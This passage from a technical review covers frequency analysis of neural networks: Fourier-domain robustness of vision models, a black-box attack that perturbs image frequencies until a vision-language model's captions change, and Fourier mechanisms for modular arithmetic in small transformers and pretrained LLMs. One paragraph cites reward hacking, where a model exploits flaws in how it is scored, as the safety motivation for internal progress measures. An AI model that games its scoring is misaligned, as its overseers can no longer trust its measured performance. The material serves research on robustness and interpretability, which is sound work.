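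A firmer link between training and robustness exists for a very simple type of network. Faghri and colleagues consider two-layer convolutional networks with no non-linear steps, trained on data that a linear rule can separate. Such a network computes $w \cdot x$ for some overall weights $w$. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to the solution with the smallest sum of Fourier amplitudes, $\|\hat w\|_1$, among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For any change $\delta$ to the input,

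$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|\hat w\|_1\, \|\hat\delta\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\hat\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest Fourier amplitude in the change. To alter the answer for a training example, an attacker must move its score by at least 1, and so needs an amplitude of at least $1/\|\hat w\|_1$ at some frequency. Since training makes $\|\hat w\|_1$ as small as possible, it makes this minimum as large as possible.

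According to the result, training favours weights with few strong frequencies, whether those are high or low. The guarantee of best resistance covers only attacks whose size is measured by their largest Fourier amplitude. For deep networks, Basile and colleagues describe some theoretical studies that find the biases of gradient descent help robustness and others that find they harm it.

### Vision transformers and multimodal models

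Most of these tests used convolutional networks. Newer systems often use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use self-attention to exchange information between all of them. When Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated their filtering test on three vision transformers, accuracy was 10–20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, even when only low frequencies remained. They conclude that attacks on transformers act mainly through low and medium frequencies.

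One possible reason, cited in *Beyond Compression* (2026), is that self-attention works like a low-pass filter and weakens high frequencies a little more at each layer. But the vision transformer that Krishnamachari and colleagues measured was sensitive to medium and high frequencies. They used gradients on clean images and a network trained on ImageNet, while Chen, Yang and colleagues filtered attacked images from CIFAR-10 and other small-image datasets. Without both tests on the same model, we can't tell whether the architecture or the method explains the difference.

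Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, often use CLIP's image encoder to turn pictures into vectors. Nie and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP is most sensitive to medium and high frequencies. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared it with an adversarially fine-tuned version, whose first layer amplified low frequencies and suppressed high ones. The fine-tuned version's early attention also became nearly independent of the picture, with an average similarity between attention patterns of 0.95, compared with 0.37 for ordinary CLIP. Yin and colleagues saw the same shift towards low frequencies in small classifiers, so it would be sensible to test encoders like this on fog and low contrast before using them.

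*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* reports that the text prompt changes which image scales a multimodal model uses, and links longer prompts to greater robustness. One heat map per model is then not enough, because a different prompt could produce a different map.

Removing a band of low frequencies changes a photograph far more than removing a band of high ones, so a larger drop in accuracy may only reflect the larger change. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this, both when removing frequencies and when adding noise to them, by adjusting each change until the total distortion is the same for every band.

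An attacker can exploit these sensitivities without access to the model's weights. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) makes many slightly different versions of a picture by altering its medium frequencies, has the model caption each one, and keeps the version whose caption differs most from the original caption. It repeats this until the similarity between the two captions falls below a set threshold. The changes are meant to be imperceptible to people.

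### Why text has no image frequency

Frequency is meaningful for images because pixels are numbers on a regular grid. A brightness of 0.51 is almost the same as 0.50, and adding a faint wave to a picture produces another picture.

Text has an order but no scale of values comparable to an image's. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number assigned to each token is arbitrary. If the tokens for "the cat sat" were 5, 900 and 12, the Fourier transform of that sequence would describe the numbering rather than the sentence, and renumbering the tokens would change the whole spectrum even though the words stayed the same. It is also impossible to add a faint wave to the sentence, because there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "sat".

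Researchers can instead transform the vectors that a model computes for the tokens, along the length of the text. Slow waves then describe what stays similar over a long passage, and fast waves describe what changes from one token to the next. But the result depends on the model and the layer as well as the text, and a small change to the vectors usually doesn't correspond to any sentence an attacker could type. A heat map made this way would show how the model responds to changes in its own activations rather than to changes in the text.

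## Recovering the algorithm a small network has learned

The numbers in an arithmetic task have a meaningful order, unlike the arbitrary numbers assigned to words. A network trained to add tokens that stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on may do so partly by using waves along that order.

The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. The input is "a b =". Four attention heads move information from the two numbers to the "=" position, a layer of 512 neurons processes it, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

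### The procedure

Because the task is so small, an investigator can run the network on every input it could ever receive. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Choose an activation, such as the output of one neuron, and record its value for every pair (a, b) in a 113 × 113 table.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the table. This rewrites it as a sum of products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Each wave completes $k$ cycles as the number goes once round from 0 to 113.
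3. Look for a few frequencies whose coefficients are much larger than the rest.
4. Fit a trigonometric formula that uses only those frequencies, and calculate how much of the activation's variance it explains.
5. Delete those frequencies from the network's calculation and measure its performance. Then restore them, delete everything else, and measure again.

There are 56 distinct frequencies, since $k$ and $113-k$ describe the same wave. Only six had large components in the network's embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector. Five of them mattered in later layers: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The transform of the output scores had 20 large components, four for each of these five frequencies. Most neurons specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

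Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns addition into rotation. The embedding represents each number by its cosine and sine at each of the five frequencies, which places it on five circles. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two numbers using the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

where $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and the matching identity for sines. For each candidate answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and adds the results for the five frequencies. This sum is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

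By the identity, the Fourier coefficients of the two products must be equal in size and opposite in sign. For frequency 14, the direction that the output layer reads from the neurons contained $44.6\cos\cos - 43.6\sin\sin$, and a multiple of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ explained 93% of its variance. Across all ten such directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency), the figure was between 93% and 98%.

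### Why the network needs several frequencies

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. The score for candidate $c$ at frequency $k$ is $\cos(2\pi k(5+4-c)/7)$.

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
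| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38 over the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3. The other two frequencies give their highest wrong scores to different answers. With all three frequencies added together, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the right one scores 3.5 higher.

With a single frequency modulo 113, the right answer outscores the best wrong answer by only about 0.0015. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves clearly separates it from the right one. Five frequencies are enough for the network because the margin has to be comfortable, not as large as possible.

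### Deleting and keeping frequencies

A good fit shows that a pattern is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed parts of the calculation and measured the loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right answer). Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
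| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions read from the neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

One wrong answer among the 12,769 pairs would raise the average loss above 0.00005, so the network is perfectly accurate in every row except the last, where it does worse than guessing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the other 51 did not raise it. The five frequencies are therefore necessary, and the rows that keep only those frequencies show that they are also sufficient.

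Keeping only the five frequencies even reduced the loss, which suggests that the rest is noise. But the improvement has no practical importance, because the network already made no mistakes.

Four more networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of three or four frequencies. Deleting each network's frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11. The same analysis worked for networks with two layers and for addition modulo 53 and 109. It worked less well for networks trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random. With 20% dropout, the networks used eight or nine frequencies, and the cosine formula explained only 71–74% of the variance in their scores.

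### Watching the algorithm form

The network memorised its training pairs early, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose quickly to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after leaving a training run going while on holiday.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they defined two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output scores, so it falls as the Fourier algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

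The two measures divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was not yet using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, passes 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
- **Cleanup, passes 9,400 to 14,000.** The network shed its memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

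The algorithm took about 8,000 passes to form, and results on the ordinary test hardly changed during that time. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the late jump as the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with memorisation. Until then, noise from memorisation had been interfering with the algorithm.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably causes the switch. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the Fourier algorithm does, so the penalty gradually favours the algorithm. Networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation never switched.

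Safety researchers were interested because some abilities of larger models also seem to appear suddenly. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that increasing a model's parameter count by as little as 30% can lead to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its performance is scored. If such behaviour also builds up gradually inside the model, an internal measure might detect it before any behavioural test does.

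Their two measures couldn't have given that warning, because calculating them requires knowing the finished network's frequencies. A variant avoids this by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. But the investigator must still know that the task is modular addition and expect a Fourier solution. The measures also don't predict when the jump will come. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that algorithms found in small models might at least indicate which parts of a larger model to track.

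The delay also depends on scarce data. When the training set included 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised straight away. A model trained on an endless supply of fresh five-digit sums also showed no gap between training and test loss, but it still learned individual digits of the answer in sudden steps, so ability can jump without grokking.

### One spectrum, two algorithms

The frequencies in a network's embedding show how it represents its inputs, but not what it computes from them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two different algorithms that use the same circular embeddings.

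The algorithm described above, called the "clock", adds the two angles, which requires multiplying their cosines and sines. Attention can do this because it multiplies one set of numbers computed from the input by another.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the average of the two points instead. In the example modulo 7 at frequency 1, one step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, and their average points towards 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps, so the answer is 2.

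Averaging is a simple linear operation, and the doubling needs only absolute values, since

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

Two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can together compute an absolute value, with one handling positive inputs and the other handling negative inputs. The network therefore doesn't need attention to multiply anything.

The drawback is that the average of two points on opposite sides of a circle lies near the centre, where its direction is hard to read. This changes the output score:

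$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the extra factor at frequency 1 is 0.90, so it has little effect. For 6 + 3, which has the same answer, the factor is 0.22, which shrinks the right answer's lead over its neighbours from 0.38 to 0.08. At frequency 2 the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90, so the circle at that frequency can make up for the weak one at frequency 1.

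Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to treat all positions equally:

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of changing a's vector and b's vector | 99% | 33% |
| Independence of the right answer's score from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
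| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The network with fixed attention behaved like the pizza algorithm. With only one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to 33%, and the network got no answers right at certain values of a − b.

The two spectra would not have revealed where those errors fall, so an investigator who stops after finding the strong frequencies could know every circle in the embedding but not which inputs the network is most likely to get wrong.

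Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched, and some networks seemed to use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

Many runs fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves. Nanda and colleagues had found a version of the Fourier algorithm in every accurate network that they trained with weight decay, but they used a looser standard. Some networks that fail the strict test may therefore still be using a similar algorithm.

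### Attempts to unify the two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one strategy. The paper compares this strategy to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For instance, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

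A network's frequencies narrow down the answer less exactly. A neuron is active when the answer is in a group of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer is in an active neuron's group at every frequency. The number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a good margin then grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so a modulus of a million would need only about twice as many as a modulus of a thousand. In clock, pizza and simpler networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

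This explains why such different networks use so few frequencies. But it is a higher-level description that leaves out the detail separating a clock from a pizza. An investigator could not learn from it that 6 + 3 is harder than 5 + 4.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock exists in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the values that enter each group. In a clock, these values should trace a ring, because the angles have already been added. But in both networks they filled a disc, as the averages in a pizza do, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variance.

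Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons contain products of cosines doesn't refute this, because they measured the neurons' outputs, and setting negative values to zero creates such products by itself. However, they also found two attention heads that seemed to do the multiplying. The comparison of discs covers the neurons' inputs, while the tests in the table above mostly concern the final scores. Two networks can process the same disc differently, so the disc alone doesn't explain why one network's scores depend so much more on a − b.

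### Multiplication and the choice of basis

Small transformers also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but their ordinary Fourier spectrum looks very different from the one for addition. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tracked addition by how few frequencies dominated the weights. That measure suited multiplication less well, so they tracked multiplication by whether the sines or the cosines dominated. The different spectrum does not necessarily mean that multiplication uses a messier algorithm.

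Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, shows that the mess comes from putting the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The number 3 is called a generator, and the exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, which wrap round at 6 because $3^6 = 1$ modulo 7. For example, the logarithms of 5 and 4 happen to be 5 and 4. They sum to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so the product is $3^3 = 6$ modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

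Suppose a network stores a wave that completes one cycle over these logarithms. In the order of the table, its values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and their Fourier transform contains one frequency. Reordered to match the numbers 1 to 6, the values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, and the transform contains all three possible frequencies.

Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as before to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it in both orders. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how concentrated a spectrum is, from 0 for perfectly even to 1 for a single spike.

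| Measure | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Strong frequencies | None | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The relabelling leaves the analyst almost no freedom to search for a favourable result. Once a generator is chosen, the task determines the logarithms, and a different generator would change which frequencies are strong but not how many.

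It may also explain the pattern Furuta and colleagues saw. The logarithms of $a$ and $113-a$ always differ by 56, which is half of 112. A wave with an even frequency over the logarithms therefore has the same value at both numbers, so it consists only of cosines when the numbers are put back in their usual order. A wave with an odd frequency changes sign between them, so it consists only of sines.

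Nguyen's evidence consists of spectra and fits to neurons. It doesn't include a test that deletes frequencies, but the four frequencies suggest a clear one. Three of them are even, so they give the same score to an answer and its negative, such as 6 and 107, and only frequency 47 distinguishes the two. If the account is right, deleting frequency 47 should make the network confuse each product with its negative, and accuracy should fall to about half.

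Sparse spectra also appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and the mechanism appeared in about 80% of networks with different starting weights. It isn't clear what the other 20% did.

An investigator who knows that a network multiplies can work out how to order the numbers. Without that knowledge, a flat spectrum is inconclusive, because the network may have no simple algorithm or the numbers may be in the wrong order.

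### Addition with pictures

Researchers have since looked for the same algorithm in other kinds of model. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used the letters A to W to stand for the numbers 0 to 22. They trained a diffusion model to take pictures of two letters and draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

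When each number had one fixed picture, the model used frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The formulas for $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explained between 87% and 96% of the variance in the directions associated with the answer. Kim and colleagues measured this before the neurons' non-linear step, where products of the two inputs already dominated. The clock algorithm predicts this, so attention may multiply the inputs in this model even if it doesn't in the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined.

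With 256 pictures of each letter, the model needed an extra layer of neurons before attention to sort the pictures by letter. With that layer, it drew the right letter for 94% of unseen pairs.

For the causal check, Kim and colleagues used this harder version and replaced the unfinished answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter partway through the 50 steps. If they did this early, the model could still turn it into the right letter. From step 20 onwards it never did, and only cleaned up the wrong one. The concentration of the spectrum in a few frequencies broke down at about the same time. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which this breakdown accelerated most was a good predictor of the step at which correction failed ($R^2 = 0.84$).

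This intervention changes the picture but does not manipulate the frequencies directly. It gives good evidence about when the model does arithmetic, but weaker evidence that the model uses those four frequencies to do it. Deleting them, as the original study did, would test this more directly.

### Addition in two languages

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained each transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages, which had separate tokens for every number. They analysed 20 models for each of five combinations of operations. Deleting the chosen Fourier directions lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every model.

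They also tested whether the models used the same internal mechanism for both languages. For models that learned only addition, they found the eight directions in which the answers varied most in one language and deleted those directions while the model worked in the other. Accuracy fell by 99 points. Deleting the corresponding directions from a separately trained model lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the drop was not simply the effect of removing any eight directions.

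Yet the model did not use the shared directions in the same way for both languages. When it worked out a sum in one language and Riemenschneider and Frank read the answer with the other language's output tokens, the answer was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance.

This is because addition alone does not determine which number is which. Modulo 7, doubling every number turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 3 + 1 = 4, which is also correct. Modulo 113, 12,656 relabellings keep every sum true, so the task does not require the languages to use the same one. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Taking the larger of two numbers identifies every number, because a relabelling would change their order.

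The table shows how often the other language's tokens gave the right answer, and how well a simple classifier trained in only one language transferred. Chance for the classifier is 50%.

| Operations learned | Zero read correctly | Other answers read correctly | Classifier for "the sum is 0" | Classifier for "the sum is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 66% | 1% | 81% | 52% |
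| Addition and maximum | 27% | 12% | 78% | 77% |

Learning the maximum as well as addition raised the average cosine similarity between matching answers to 0.84, compared with 0.02 for addition alone. Even then, most answers could not be read with the other language's tokens, although the classifiers transferred fairly well.

Riemenschneider and Frank point to related number representations in pretrained language models, where many other factors, such as shared words and translated texts, can also align the representations of different languages. In this controlled setting, the deletion tests identified the directions both languages depend on, but a classifier trained on those directions in one language could still be useless in the other.

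## Checking for Fourier structure in pretrained language models

The small transformers that learned modular addition were trained only on sums. A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, and nobody can run it on every possible input. But whole numbers have a natural order, so researchers can still check whether the model's internal representations of numbers vary periodically as the numbers increase.

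### The procedure

1. Record the model's representation of each number from 0 to 999, one row per number. Llama 3 has a single token for each of these numbers, which makes the table easy to build.
2. Subtract the average row and take the Fourier transform down each column.
3. For each frequency, add up the squared amplitudes across all columns, and look for peaks. A wave that repeats every ten numbers completes 100 cycles between 0 and 1,000, so period 10 appears at k = 100. Periods 5 and 2 appear at 200 and 500.
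4. Train a simple classifier to read the matching property, such as the last digit, from the representation.
5. Remove or replace the waves while the model is working, and see whether its answers change.

Even how many numbers are included can affect the peaks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a peak at period 2 in the language model GPT-J when they used 360 numbers, but not when they used 361. An odd count doesn't contain a whole number of two-step cycles, so part of the wave's strength leaks into other coefficients. They kept period 2 in their analysis because interventions showed it affected the model's answers.

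### Slow waves for size, fast waves for digits

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. They trained it until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

Each layer of the model has an attention module and a block of neurons called an MLP. Both add their outputs to a running total, which the model converts into a score for every token. Zhou and colleagues applied this conversion to each module's output separately to see which answers' scores it raised. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Some modules raised the scores of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, did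 this for even numbers, and nearly all the attention modules showed patterns of this kind.

They then took the Fourier transform of these scores over the numbers from 0 to 520. The transforms for both kinds of module had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but only those for the MLPs also had strong low-frequency components.

The model needs both slow and fast waves. Suppose the right answer is 108 and a wave with period 520 peaks there. It gives 108 a score of 1 and gives 107 and 109 a score of 0.99993, so a tiny error in placing the peak would make the model pick the wrong number. A wave with period 2 gives 107 and 109 a score of −1, but it gives every even number the same score as 108. A wave with period 10 can't separate 108 from 98 or 118. The slow waves have to rule out these other numbers.

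To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered the modules' outputs, making the smallest change that removed the chosen frequencies from the number scores. They counted a wave as slow if its period was longer than about 10.4. The table shows accuracy after each change.

| Outputs filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

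The model's errors also fit the explanation. Without low-frequency components in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without high-frequency components in the attention modules, it was off by less than 6.

The division of labour isn't complete, though. Removing fast waves from the MLPs does almost no damage by itself, but it does a lot if the fast waves in the attention modules have already been removed. The MLPs therefore carry fast waves that can partly replace those from the attention modules.

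The high-frequency components came from training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, it had no high-frequency peaks. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller model, reached only 54% when trained this way, but it reached 100% with all five random seeds when given fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model.

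The evidence is weaker for models that Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune. GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar peaks, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't inspect the internals of those models. A person who adds column by column and forgets to carry also makes errors of exactly 10, so this pattern doesn't establish that a model uses waves.

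### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on adding two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

The numbers' representations varied along a line as well as in cycles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark described them as a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They fitted each number $a$ with nine functions:

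$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big].$$

A matrix, fitted by linear regression, converts these nine values into an estimate of the model's full representation of $a$.

The main test was activation patching. To test the fit for 30 in the sum 30 + 12, an investigator runs the model on a different sum, such as 71 + 12, and replaces its representation of 71 with the helix estimate for 30. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the score for 42 should rise. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each replacement worked best.

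| Replacement | Rise in score | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own representation | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Top nine singular vectors | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than the nine singular vectors, even though no other nine directions capture more variance. So the directions in which representations vary most are not always the ones a model relies on.

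A fit with nine functions might succeed just because it is flexible, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order. That helix had no effect on the answers. They also found that deleting the helix directions did about as much damage as deleting the whole representation.

The helix left out something that matters for other tasks. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix achieved 5.16 out of a possible 7.86, while the nine singular vectors achieved 6.65.

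In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted wave formulas, the model kept about 75% of that performance. The account of GPT-J is therefore much less complete than the account of the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where a similar replacement barely reduced performance.

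Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so their evidence doesn't fully support the name. Finding a wave in $a + b$ doesn't show whether GPT-J uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because both produce one. Llama3.1-8B may work differently, because the helix for the sum explained less of its behaviour.

### Peaks without usable structure

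*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by the four researchers from the GPT-2-XL study and Mikhail Belkin, warns about relying on peaks. It found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined that was trained on natural text. These included transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, other architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign each word a fixed vector.

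The peaks appeared even without a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 53 or 207.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They report Cohen's κ, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

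Guessing gives a κ of 0 and perfect classification gives 100%. For last digits, where T = 10, a κ of 85% means the classifier is right about 87% of the time.

They trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, sometimes after scrambling the numbers. All the systems in this table had the peaks:

| System | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% |
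| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 78% |
| Transformer that never sees two numbers together | 45% |
| word2vec, an older word-vector method | 29% |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between documents | 29% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Near 0 |
| Transformer, each number replaced by a random draw | Near 0 |

The random draws preserved how often each number appeared but removed its connection to the surrounding text. Frequency of occurrence alone was enough to create the peaks, but the model needed context to learn a usable last digit. Both the surrounding text and other nearby numbers contributed to this learning.

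The LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. To see how this can happen, group the numbers by their remainder after division by $T$. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$, $\mu$ the average of all $N$ embeddings, and $\Phi_T$ the total squared amplitude at period $T$ and its harmonics ($T/2$, $T/3$ and so on). Fu and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

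A peak therefore shows that the groups have different averages, but not how widely each group's members are scattered, so the groups may overlap almost completely.

A simplified version of their example uses the numbers 0 to 24 and period 5. Give each number a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = (n \bmod 5) + B\lfloor n/5 \rfloor,$$

where the last term counts how many complete fives fit into $n$. If $B$ is 0.1, the numbers 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 lie between 0 and 0.4, the numbers 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 lie between 1 and 1.4, and so on. Four cuts separate the five groups perfectly. If $B$ is 10, the numbers lie in their usual order with gaps after every fifth one, so the groups are thoroughly mixed and a linear classifier can't exceed 36%. The amplitudes at period 5 and its harmonics are identical in both cases, because $B$ moves all the group averages by the same amount.

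Whitening exposed the hidden shift in the earlier example of poisoned data, but it wouldn't help here because it would stretch the gaps between groups and the scatter within them equally. In the LSTM, the periodic signal lay in directions where the numbers also varied for other reasons. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, raised κ for the last digit from near zero to 39%.

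Fu and colleagues criticize studies that inferred modular structure from spectra, including those by Nanda and by Zhou. The criticism is fair for the embeddings and the models that Zhou and colleagues only inspected. It doesn't undermine their filtering tests on GPT-2-XL or the deletion tests on the small network, since both changed the computation and measured the effect on performance.

Even when a classifier succeeds, the model may not use the information. Fu and colleagues found that their ordinary transformer learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But the second model also lacked everything else that can be learned about numbers from text, so the last digit may not explain the difference.

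### What the tokenizer and the optimizer change

An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes during training. For models trained on text, the choice between Muon and AdamW, two common optimizers, barely affected the peaks but did affect how readable the last digit was. Muon was better for the transformer (κ of 85% versus 72%), while AdamW was slightly better for Mamba-2 (80% versus 77%).

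The tokenizer mattered more when Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When sums had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split each number into three-digit blocks, and training with either optimizer produced sharp Fourier peaks and nearly perfect classification of remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When sums went up to only 999, every number was a single token. The peaks then depended on the optimizer and the random seed, and classification stayed near chance.

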